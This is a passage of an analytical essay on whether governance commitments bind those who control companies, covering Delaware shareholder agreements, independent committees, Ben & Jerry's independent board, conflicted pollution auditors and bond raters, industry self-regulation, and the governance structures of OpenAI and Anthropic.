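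Laster described another of these contracts in *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, Inc.* (2026). The founders of Goosehead, Mark and Robyn Jones, and their fellow owners took the business public in 2018. As long as they held 10% of the shares, they could veto mergers, new lines of business and the hiring or firing of senior officers. They could also nominate most of the board. They have since sold their majority. In September 2022 the company made the founders' 30-year-old son its chief financial officer, and the publicly traded shares lost more than 21% of their value, over $243 million, in a day. A shareholder sued, and the settlement that Laster approved in June 2026 removed the veto over hiring and added a fiduciary out. The founders can still go to court and argue that the board had no good reason to use it.

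Section 122(18) therefore lets a board bind its successors quite firmly, but only through promises to a shareholder. Ken Moelis could release his bank from its promises whenever he liked, and he had no reason to enforce any that didn't suit him. The firm's customers could use the section only if they, or someone acting for them, owned shares. In principle, a consumer group could buy a share and ask for a contract giving it a veto over sales of faulty products. The board would have to explain to the other shareholders what the company got in return.

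### Committees chosen by the shareholder they judge

When a controlling shareholder wants to sell something to the company, or to buy out its other shareholders, he has to agree on a price with directors who owe their seats to his votes. Boards usually give the decision to a committee of directors with no financial ties to him, but he helped elect them too and can decline to re-elect them.

At Southern Peru Copper, a board committee failed to stand up to the majority owner, Grupo México. In 2004 Grupo México asked Southern Peru to pay about $3.1 billion in shares for Minera México, a private mining company. The committee's own bankers could not value Minera at nearly that much. Instead of refusing, the committee looked for other ways of valuing the two companies that would make the price seem fair, and agreed to something close to the original request. In 2011 a Delaware judge, Leo Strine,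 ordered Grupo México to pay damages that came to more than $2 billion with interest. He thought the committee had a "controlled mindset" and had never seriously considered turning the deal down.

The Delaware Supreme Court set out stronger protections in *Kahn v. M&F Worldwide* (2014). Ronald Perelman's holding company owned 43% of M&F Worldwide and in 2011 offered $24 a share for the rest, which had last traded at $16.96. His company said from the start that it would go ahead only if an independent committee and a majority of the other shareholders both approved. The committee negotiated the price up to $25, and holders of about 65% of the other shares voted in favour.

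The court held that judges should not second-guess the price when a controller accepts both conditions in advance. The committee must be independent, choose its own advisers, have the power to reject the deal for good, and negotiate carefully. The shareholders must have the facts and be free from pressure. If a controller used only one of these protections and someone sued, the controller would still have to prove that the deal was fair or, at best, the other side would have to prove that it was unfair. The controller must accept both conditions in advance because it might otherwise offer the committee a shareholder vote in place of a higher price.

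In March 2025 Delaware's legislature relaxed these rules by amending section 144. A controller who wants to take the company private still needs both approvals to be safe from a lawsuit over fairness, but for other deals either one is enough. If the board of a listed company decides that a director meets the stock exchange's test of independence, judges must presume that he is disinterested unless the person suing has substantial and specific facts to the contrary. The fact that the controller nominated or elected him doesn't by itself count as evidence against that presumption.

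It is difficult to measure how hard these committees bargain, because nobody can see the price a controller would have paid under more pressure. Restrepo (2021) compared buyouts before and after the M&F Worldwide ruling. Controllers used the double protection more often afterwards, but he found no clear change in what the other shareholders received. Perhaps the earlier committees already bargained well, or perhaps the extra vote adds little because shareholders nearly always accept an offer above the market price. The extra dollar in Perelman's case, about 4%, fits either explanation.

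Lin (2019) pointed out that a controller can also reward a cooperative director later with a seat on another board, so even a director with no existing tie to the controller may have reason to please him. Bebchuk and Hamdani (2017) proposed giving public investors a say in choosing some of the independent directors. Italian law already reserves at least one board seat in listed companies for a candidate of the minority shareholders.

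All these protections are for other shareholders, who can vote and sue. A safety committee protects people who can do neither, so it is likely to be weaker than a committee that negotiates a price.

### Rules that outlast an election

A company that wants a rule to survive a change of directors can use several other tools.

| Tool | Who can end it | Who can go to court if the company ignores it |
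|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The next board | Shareholders, if the directors breached their duties |
| Charter term that needs an 80% vote | The board and holders of 80% of the votes | Shareholders |
| Special class of shares with a veto | The holders of that class | The holders of that class |
| Public benefit status | The board and holders of a majority of the votes | Shareholders with a large enough stake |
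| Foundation that controls the company | The foundation's own board, within its legal purpose | Usually a public official |

The charter is the obvious place for a lasting rule. The board must propose any amendment, and holders of a majority of all the voting shares must approve it. The charter can require more than a majority. If changing a rule takes 80% and the owners of 25% of the shares don't vote, the rest can't change it even if they all agree. Delaware also closes the loophole in Posner and Vermeule's bicycle example by requiring an 80% vote to remove the 80% requirement. A charter can also stagger elections, so that shareholders choose only a third of the directors each year and need two annual meetings to replace a majority.

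Companies can sometimes escape a charter by merging. In 1998 Avatex planned to merge into a shell company called Xetava, which would have eliminated the special rights of its preferred shareholders. The Delaware Supreme Court let those shareholders vote on the merger as a class only because the charter covered changes made "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise". In a similar 1989 case, the Court of Chancery had denied preferred shareholders a class vote because the charter didn't mention mergers.

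Special classes of shares are harder to get around. A founder who owns 10% of a company's shares, each with ten votes, has about 53% of the votes if all the other shares have one. Companies normally use such shares to protect founders from investors, so the founder can still change his mind. The shares protect outsiders only if someone who wants the promise kept holds them. Anthropic gave a special class of shares to its Long-Term Benefit Trust.

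A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Delaware has allowed them since 2013. The people affected cannot enforce this duty. Only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the company, or, if it is listed, $2 million worth of shares if that is less, can sue over the balancing. Dropping the status originally took a two-thirds vote, but since 2020 an ordinary majority has been enough. The status gives directors a good defence if shareholders sue them for keeping an expensive promise, but it does little to stop them from breaking one.

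Foundations go further by taking control away from ordinary shareholders. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has about 77% of the votes in the Danish drug company, though it owns only about 28% of the shares. Thomsen and colleagues (2018) found that foundation-owned Danish companies replaced their managers less often and survived longer than other companies. Foundations tend to own companies that were already successful, so the comparison may overstate the benefits of foundation ownership. A foundation can also be a demanding owner. In late 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation disagreed with the company's chairman about how much to change the board, and he and six other directors left.

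A foundation's trustees can change their minds too. In 2002 the trustees of the Hershey Trust, which controls the chocolate company and pays for a school for poor children, tried to sell the company. The Pennsylvania attorney general, who was running for governor, went to court to stop them, and they turned down $12.5 billion from Wrigley. The people who protested most were worried about jobs in the town. The school might have been better off with the money, so an official with the power to enforce a foundation's purpose may use it to protect other people's interests.

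### Ben & Jerry's

The ice cream company Ben & Jerry's had independent directors whom its owner could not choose or dismiss. Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded it in Vermont in 1978 and used it to support progressive causes. By 1999 its shares had lost nearly half their peak value, and in 2000 Unilever bought it for a reported $326 million.

Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, set out the terms of Ben & Jerry's sale to Unilever. Unilever filled two of the 11 seats on the board. Independent directors held the other nine, chose their own successors, and could be removed only if a majority of them requested it. The board had the main responsibility for the company's social mission. It could also stop the chief executive from using or licensing the trademark in ways the board reasonably thought would damage the brand. Unilever controlled nearly everything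 else, including the money and the choice of chief executive.

For 20 years, Unilever and the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's settled their disputes in private. The directors say that in 2008 they persuaded Unilever not to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. Then, on 19 July 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling its ice cream in the Israeli-occupied territories and would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract, which expired at the end of 2022. It also said that it would stay in Israel under a different arrangement, a sentence the chief executive had added against the board's wishes. The people who ran the website worked for him, so the directors had to give their own version to NBC.

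At least six American states told their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities over a decision the company had opposed. New York's fund alone held $111 million of its shares. Unilever's market value fell by almost $10 billion within days, but it had also just reported disappointing results, so the boycott can't account for the whole fall.

The licensee, Avi Zinger, also sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled by permanently giving him the rights he needed to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories under its Hebrew and Arabic names. The directors could veto what the chief executive did with the trademark, but Unilever made this deal itself. The directors sued on 5 July, after the deal had closed, and a judge refused to suspend it.

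The directors did win some money in a settlement in December 2022. Unilever agreed to pay $2.5 million in each of the next two years to human rights groups chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, subject to Unilever's reasonable consent. An amendment in 2023 added $2 million a year for at least ten years to buy Palestinian almonds or help the farmers who grow them. The disclosed terms came to about $25 million, a small amount for a company of Unilever's size to pay to prevail in the dispute.

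Even these payments led to arguments. Unilever rejected the groups that Mittal chose in 2023, and an arbitrator found the rejection reasonable. In November 2024 the board sued again, accusing Unilever of withholding money and blocking the board's statements about Gaza. Unilever denied censoring anyone. In June 2025 Unilever stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, which had been receiving about $5 million a year, saying the trustees were resisting an audit.

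The board's protected membership lasted only until the end of 2025, although van den Hoek (2025) had judged it "surprisingly resilient" that spring in *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers*. In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company and kept 19.9% of the shares. Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to impose a nine-year term limit that counted years already served, which made Mittal and two other directors ineligible. It also required directors to sign its code of conduct, and the remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign. Magnum could therefore say that it hadn't removed anyone.

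The former directors challenged the new rules, and the foundation joined their lawsuit in March 2026. On 21 August Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth. Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026) reports that he concluded the merger agreement gave neither the directors nor the foundation the right to sue on the company's behalf, even over who sits on the board. They may still challenge the eligibility rules and sue over the missed payments. The 2000 agreement contained detailed protections for the directors' seats but didn't clearly specify who could sue if the owner ignored them.

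The following week the company named three new directors and said it would replace the foundation. Cohen told Wells-Spackman (2026), in *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, that the appointments were improper, while a spokesperson said they followed the merger agreement. In September Magnum filed its own claims, accusing Mittal of creating a toxic culture and steering about $350,000 of foundation money to a nonprofit she had founded, according to News India Times' *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Anuradha Mittal Fostered Toxic Culture*. Her lawyer calls this character assassination, and she is suing for defamation. Whoever is right, the 2000 terms gave nobody outside the independent group a way to dismiss a bad director. Fried and Reiter, who think the directors went beyond their mission, see this as the central flaw. But the directors failed in Israel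 because Unilever could act without them, and a board that was easier to dismiss would not have stopped Unilever either.

Ben & Jerry's founders want to move the company into employee ownership, but Magnum says it isn't for sale. The foundation says it will close by the end of 2026 because Magnum cut its funding, an account Magnum disputes. Cohen has been campaigning against Magnum, but customers don't seem to have punished it. Ben & Jerry's sales were up 9% for the year by the end of September, according to Brady (2026), in *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner*.

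## Does an inspector chosen and paid by the inspected tell the truth?

Unilever could not dismiss the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's, but most companies can replace the people who check on them. The accountant who audits a company's books, the engineer who measures its pollution and the agency that rates its bonds usually depend on fees from that company and hope to be hired again. The inspector is the guarantor, the company is the controller, and the audience is whoever relies on the report. A company that dislikes a report can look for a more obliging inspector next year instead of overriding it.

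### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on such inspectors comes from Gujarat, in western India. In 1996 its High Court introduced a scheme that required highly polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. Factories later studied in an experiment had to hire and pay a private audit firm, whose staff visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the factory and the state regulator. To limit the conflict of interest, the scheme barred firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row and let the regulator withdraw a firm's certificate for false reports.

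These safeguards achieved little. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out. Many auditors probably did not take all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. Their sample was 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For about half of these, chosen at random, they changed the auditors' terms for two years:

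1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. The auditor earned a flat 45,000 rupees from a common pool, whatever the report said.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made surprise visits to repeat one in five of the auditors' readings.
4. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

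The remaining factories went on choosing and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges made surprise visits to some of these too. Auditors had reported that 93% of the factories met the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but only 41% met it when the colleges measured. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as legal.

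Under the new terms, false reports of compliance fell by 80%. Some auditors still altered their figures, since 39% of their particle readings were just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings. Several audit firms worked under both sets of terms at once, and the same firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a legal reading under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

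Factories also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories with the new terms (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This fits the way the regulator punished offenders, which made an honest report matter most to the worst polluters. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, and in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

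The evidence about inspectors' honesty is firmer than the evidence about pollution. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the difference in pollution, which shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings. They thought the extreme readings were genuine because the same factories already had poor records.

The factories got the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which ones mattered, or whether having someone else pay the inspector is enough to make him honest. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without re-checks, a higher fee might just be extra profit for the auditor, or go back to the factory as a discount. If factories still did the hiring, re-checks would have to outweigh the value to auditors of a reputation for leniency. If auditors were randomly assigned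 but paid the old price, the fee wouldn't cover the tests. The only clue about a single part is that reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began in the second year, but that comparison wasn't randomized.

Gujarat adopted part of the package. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, software has assigned the state's auditors at random since 2015, so neither the auditors nor the regulator's staff can choose who audits whom. Factories pay for the audits, but at a fixed price.

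In August 2025 India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change issued national audit rules that also call for random assignment. The rules leave fees to later guidelines and list audits commissioned by companies among an auditor's tasks, so it isn't clear how much say companies will lose over who audits them. If an auditor and a government official disagree, the official's report prevails. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* criticizes this power and points out that the rules don't require anyone to publish the audits. Outsiders would then find it hard to tell whether an official was right to overrule an auditor.

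Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to other industries or countries, and that over a longer period the people doing the re-checks might collude with auditors. But the conflict of interest is common. In every inspection market they knew of in 2013, the inspected party hired its own inspector. The same conflict now arises with the outside evaluators that AI companies choose and the auditors that some state laws will require them to hire.

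### Who pays for a bond rating?

A bond rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. American agencies once sold their ratings to investors. Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. For four years, the two agencies rated the same bonds while issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P.

Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose to match Moody's. Borrowers probably hadn't just become safer, since that should have raised Moody's ratings too. S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a category on average, which lowered the interest rate by about 0.1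 percentage points. This saved the issuer about $51,000 a year, so each bond issue must have been worth around $50 million.

In the 2012 journal version, Jiang and colleagues report that S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring in larger fees or whose issuers were less creditworthy. In those cases, the agency or the issuer had the most to gain.

Higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate, though. A company that hires an agency may also show it private information that an agency working for investors would not see. Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, found that when issuer-paid agencies were more optimistic, the companies later made higher profits. These agencies also became better and quicker at predicting defaults, relative to agencies that investors paid. If he is right, some of the increase that Jiang and colleagues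 found corrected ratings that had been too low.

The two studies agree that ratings rose but disagree about whether the companies deserved the increase. Bonsall's evidence on defaults bears directly on that question, so the 1974 episode alone is weak evidence of corrupted ratings. Later evidence looks worse for the agencies. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, in *Did Going Public Impair Moody's Credit Ratings?*, found that Moody's became more generous than S&P after it listed its shares in 2000, especially to clients who posed a greater conflict of interest. They found little sign that these higher ratings were more informative. Issuers paid Moody's before and after the listing, so the change may have come from a stronger wish for revenue.

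Defenders of issuer-paid ratings also argue that an agency's reputation is worth more to it than any one client. This should be true of a large firm, but it didn't stop the accounting firm Arthur Andersen from approving accounts that concealed much of the debt of Enron, an energy company. Enron paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, well under 1% of the firm's worldwide revenue of about $9 billion, and the scandal destroyed Andersen in 2002. The partners who handled Enron had a much larger personal stake in keeping that client than the firm as a whole did.

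The effect of an inspector's reputation also depends on who cares about it. A bond issuer wants a rating that investors will believe, because only such a rating lowers its interest rate. A factory in Gujarat mostly needed a report that would keep the regulator away, so it had reason to prefer an auditor known to be lenient. Even there, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more.

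Returning to investor-paid ratings wouldn't remove the conflict, because investors who own a bond want its rating to rise and those who have bet against it want the rating to fall. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes an experiment in which participants playing raters leaned towards the paying client's position, but less so when the rated company's investors were sophisticated and likely to notice. The common pool in Gujarat avoided the problem because nobody who paid into it could reward an auditor for a particular reading.

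### The chemical industry's promise

An industry can promise to police itself instead of having each company hire an inspector. The American chemical industry did this in October 1989, five years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Its main trade association required every member to adopt a programme called Responsible Care, with more than 100 management practices covering pollution, safety and dealings with neighbours.

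The practices specified what a company should manage but let it decide how much pollution to cut. Each company graded its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. No outsider had to check it. The association could expel a company that ignored the rules. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and in the programme's first decade the association expelled no company for ignoring the rules.

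King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether this was enough. They used the federal register of toxic emissions to follow 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each facility with others of its size in the same branch of the industry. Firms that were dirty for their size and branch were more likely to be members, and members improved more slowly than other firms.

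When King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, the difference in improvement between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. That test is weak, because few firms joined or left during the period. The study is stronger evidence that Responsible Care didn't speed up its members' improvement than that membership slowed them down. It covers only toxic emissions, so members may have done better on accidents or worker safety.

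Even so, the programme could easily have looked like a success, because the industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade. A member could truthfully have advertised this. King and Lenox had to compare members with non-members to show that the promise had added nothing measurable. They suggest that such a programme can act as a smoke screen, because a dirty firm that joins looks much like a clean one.

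The industry later tightened the programme. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry spokesman replied that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that a mandatory security programme now included third-party checks. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report crediting his research with Lenox for directly helping to improve the programme. He thinks successful programmes need impartial checks and some outside power to discipline members.

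Outside checks may not be enough if nobody acts on them. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, studied companies in China certified to standards set by ISO, an international standards body. How well these companies followed the standards depended partly on whether their customers monitored them and were likely to punish violations.

*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studied American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act, some of which had promised to police themselves. Facilities were more likely to keep this promise if regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of punishment or had a poor record of obeying the law. So a regulator may achieve more by inspecting often than by threatening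 companies into making the promise, and the companies that most need to change are the least likely to do so by themselves. The paper concludes that self-regulation is useful but can't replace ordinary enforcement.

### Enforcing just enough

Industries often start to police themselves when they fear government regulation. Chemical Processing, a trade magazine, reported the view that Responsible Care began as an attempt to head off "an avalanche of regulation". DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2005), in *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight*, modeled this situation with financial brokers who might cheat their customers. In their model, the brokers' own industry body decides how often to investigate and how heavily to punish, and it cares only about the brokers' welfare.

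In a simplified example, a broker invests a customer's money and makes a profit of either 100 or 0, with equal chances. Only the broker sees the result, so after a success he can report a failure and keep the 100. The industry body investigates a fraction p of reported failures, and a broker who is caught loses the 100 but nothing more. Cheating therefore earns him 100(1 − p) on average, and the customer has to offer a bonus of at least that much for reporting a success, or the broker will cheat.

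If the body investigates 90% of failures, a bonus of 10 is enough to keep a broker honest. If it investigates only 25%, the bonus has to be 75. Competition can't bring this down, because customers won't trust a broker who offers to work for a bonus of 10 when they know he would make more by stealing. Lax enforcement therefore keeps prices high, as an agreement to fix them would, even though no broker cheats.

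Suppose each investigation costs customers 20. A customer then keeps 40p on average after paying for the bonus and the investigations. If she could earn 10 by leaving her money in a bank, the industry body will choose p = 25%, the lowest rate at which she still uses a broker.

Suppose a government, which cares about customers, can also investigate. It is less efficient, spending 40 on each investigation plus a fixed cost of 12 per customer to run an inspectorate. If it steps in, it checks every failure that the industry body did not investigate, and the bonus falls to 0. Each customer then gains 30(1 − p) − 12, which is positive only if p is below 60%. The industry body therefore investigates exactly 60% of failures, and the government stays out.

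| Who investigates | Failures investigated | Broker's average pay | Customer's average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry body, with no threat from the government | 25% | 37.5 | 10 |
| Industry body, if an inspectorate would cost 12 | 60% | 20 | 24 |
| Industry body, if an inspectorate would cost 3 | 90% | 5 | 36 |
| Government alone, with an inspectorate that costs 12 | 100% | 0 | 18 |

The second row is the best argument for self-regulation. Customers get more from an industry body under threat of government action than from a government that does all the work itself, because the industry body's investigations are cheaper. But if the government loses interest or the money to act, the body can go back to investigating 25% of failures. An outsider will see no government investigations whether or not the threat remains, just as an outsider in Lohmann's model never sees the government override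 its central banker.

*Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight* (2016) tested the theory with people playing the parts in a laboratory, and the results matched its predictions. This is useful evidence that people respond to these incentives, but the players knew that the government could step in, whereas a real industry has to guess whether it could.

Nuclear power is the usual example of self-regulation that worked under the threat of government action. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. King and Lenox cite Joseph Rees, who judged the institute highly successful and described the federal regulator behind it as a "gorilla in the closet". The nuclear industry had few companies and little competition, so its members had less to gain by cutting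 corners than chemical firms did.

Self-regulation can also weaken the discipline that customers impose. Without an industry body, a customer who gets a suspiciously poor result may leave, and the fear of this keeps brokers fairly honest. DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2007), in *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation*, show that an industry body's investigations can crowd out this penalty, because customers rely on the body to find the cheats. Brokers may then be better off, and customers worse off, than without the body.

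The economist Silvester van Koten notes that industry bodies have a reason to cover up the violations they detect. Before a scandal, a profession benefits from promising to expose its wrongdoers, but once it has found one, publicity could hurt every member. Even so, the nuclear institute twice gave its assessment of a plant to the federal regulator, which sent its own inspectors and in one case ordered the plant to shut down.

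## Do the governance structures of AI companies bind those who control them?

The nuclear institute had a federal regulator behind it, but the companies that build the most advanced AI systems had none for most of their history. Two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, instead gave partial control of the business to people whose job includes protecting humanity from the company's pursuit of profit. These people are the guarantors and the public is the audience. The controller is harder to identify, because investors, staff and founders can all put pressure on the guarantors.

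### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. Building large AI systems soon cost more than donors would give, so in 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary and capped what investors could earn from it. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary and had a duty to OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) benefits all of humanity. The directors chose their own successors, so no investor could vote them out. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board.

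On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They told Microsoft only minutes before they told the public. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman and to any colleagues who wanted to follow him, and promised to match their pay. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept Microsoft's offer unless the board resigned. One of them was Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted for the dismissal.

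Altman returned as OpenAI's CEO after five days. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* describes a pressure campaign by Microsoft, venture capitalists and staff who held valuable equity. Only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat on the board, though Altman regained his four months later.

The staff had no right to appoint or remove a director, but their threat to leave was credible. Many of them were about to sell some of their equity in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the deal would probably have collapsed if Altman had not returned. Leaving would have cost them little, since Microsoft had promised to match their pay.

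Money probably wasn't the employees' only reason. Many admired Altman, and the directors never gave them a proper explanation. Helen Toner, one of the four directors who dismissed him, did not give examples until May 2024. One was that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. According to Fortune (2026), former directors testified that year that Altman had misled them. OpenAI's staff were the kind of specialist audience Lohmann had in mind, but the directors didn't give them the information they needed to judge the dismissal.

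The directors could have refused to give way. According to the staff's letter, the directors had told managers that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". But Microsoft had a licence to most of OpenAI's technology and was ready to employ the people who had built it. If the directors had held out, they would have controlled a company without its staff, while its researchers continued their work at Microsoft, where no nonprofit board could stop them. OpenAI's directors had the sole legal power to release the company from its mission, but this power was of little use once the staff could take the business elsewhere. Unilever likewise bypassed the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's without dismissing them.

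### What the attorneys general required

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended its nonprofit's control of the company. Investors wanted ordinary shares without a cap on profits. In a later funding round of up to $40 billion, SoftBank reserved the right to invest much less if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of 2025.

OpenAI's directors couldn't simply agree to end the nonprofit's control. The nonprofit is a charity, so the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, can go to court to enforce its charitable purpose. After talks with both offices, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. It completed its restructuring on 28 October.

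The business became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of it, Microsoft about 27%, and staff and other investors the rest. The attorneys general set several conditions:

- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore the shareholders' financial interests.
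- The Foundation's safety and security committee can make the company reduce a risk. It can also stop the release of an AI system that the company's own risk thresholds would allow.
- The committee's chair can't be a director of the company, but may attend its board meetings.
- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including that chair, must not sit on the company's board.
- OpenAI must warn the attorneys general before it makes major changes to its governance.

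Above all, an outsider would want a safety committee to have the power to stop a release. However, the committee belongs to the Foundation's board, and its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, was at first the only Foundation director who didn't also sit on the company's board. Altman sat on both. So nearly all the Foundation directors who supervised the company were supervising themselves. A second director from outside the company's board helps, but two directors can't outvote the rest.

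The Foundation also has money at stake. When OpenAI restructured, investors valued it at about $500 billion, which made the Foundation's shares worth about $130 billion. Every 1% fall in the company's value would cost the Foundation $1.3 billion. It plans to spend its money on causes such as curing diseases, so a director could sincerely believe that a risky but profitable launch would serve humanity by paying for medical research.

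Shareholders are unlikely to sue directors for putting profit ahead of the mission, so someone else has to enforce it. Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, sued OpenAI for abandoning its charitable purpose, but a federal jury ruled against him on 18 May 2026. The two attorneys general are now the outsiders best placed to hold OpenAI to its conditions. They are elected officials with many other duties, and they could agree to relax the conditions without asking the public.

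OpenAI had to keep its nonprofit in charge in 2025 because it couldn't end that arrangement without the consent of the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In 2023, its board had given in to staff and Microsoft within five days and reinstated Sam Altman as CEO, but a year of pressure from investors didn't remove the need for the attorneys general's consent.

### Anthropic's trust

In 2023 Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five people with no financial interest in the company. The trust holds Class T shares, which let it elect and remove some of the company's directors, and the number was to grow until the trust chose most of the board. Anthropic expected the trustees to leave ordinary business decisions alone and focus on extreme risks, for example by making sure that the company's leaders had an incentive to test new AI systems for catastrophic dangers before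 rushing them to market.

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, so the company can't dismiss them by refusing to renew their terms. These short terms make each trustee depend on the others, whereas short terms made King William depend on Parliament. The trustees must still consult the company's directors and chief executive about new appointments.

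In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Morley, Berger and Simmerman, lawyers who helped design the trust, explain that it is a purpose trust and so has no beneficiaries to sue the trustees. Its terms instead give the right to sue to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held enough of its stock for long enough. They would complain if the trustees sacrificed too much profit for safety, but have much less reason to complain if the trustees did nothing.

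The trustees can ask for any information reasonably needed for their work. The company may withhold some of it, for example to protect customers' confidential data or to avoid an expense far out of proportion to the information's usefulness.

The trust can also act only through the board. It can't dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the company's 2026 prospectus explicitly denies the trust any authority over daily management or strategy. If the trustees thought a new AI system too dangerous to release, they would have to persuade the directors they had chosen, or replace them with others who would vote against the release.

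The trust can also have the right to choose most of the board without using it. The business ethics professor Kingston notes that the trust's directors became a majority on 14 April 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. In May another of its directors, Jay Kreps, resigned. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found that the trust still hadn't replaced him by 7 October. Until then, its directors held three of the six occupied seats, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break most ties. The trust kept its authority to fill the seat at any time, but a guarantor that has to act to keep its power can lose some of it by delaying.

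### The failsafe

Anthropic described the trust as an experiment and made it possible to change. Morley and colleagues describe three ways of doing so:

1. The trustees and the stockholders can agree on a change.
2. Until the trustees gain the power to choose most of the board, they and the directors can agree on one.
3. A large enough majority of stockholders can make a change without the trustees' consent.

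The last route, which Anthropic calls a "failsafe", gives stockholders the power of release. The required majority was designed to grow as the trust gained power, because Anthropic expected the stakes to rise and the need to correct mistakes to fall. Most of the commitments in earlier sections instead weaken as the stakes rise. If the required majority reached 85%, for example, holders of just over 15% of the votes could block a release. But they would have to want to, and investors who buy shares for profit might not.

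*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* made the fair complaint that Anthropic had never publicly shown that the trust could do anything the stockholders disliked. Whether it could depended on the size of the majority needed to override the trust and on who held the shares, and Fried and Reiter wrote as late as May 2026 that the full details were not public. In early October, loops found nothing in the company's certificate of incorporation that let other shareholders override the trust, and concluded that the mechanism must be in the trust agreement. That agreement and a separate voting agreement were not public at the time. An outsider can't judge a promise without knowing who can cancel it, so the secrecy made the trust less credible even if its terms were strong.

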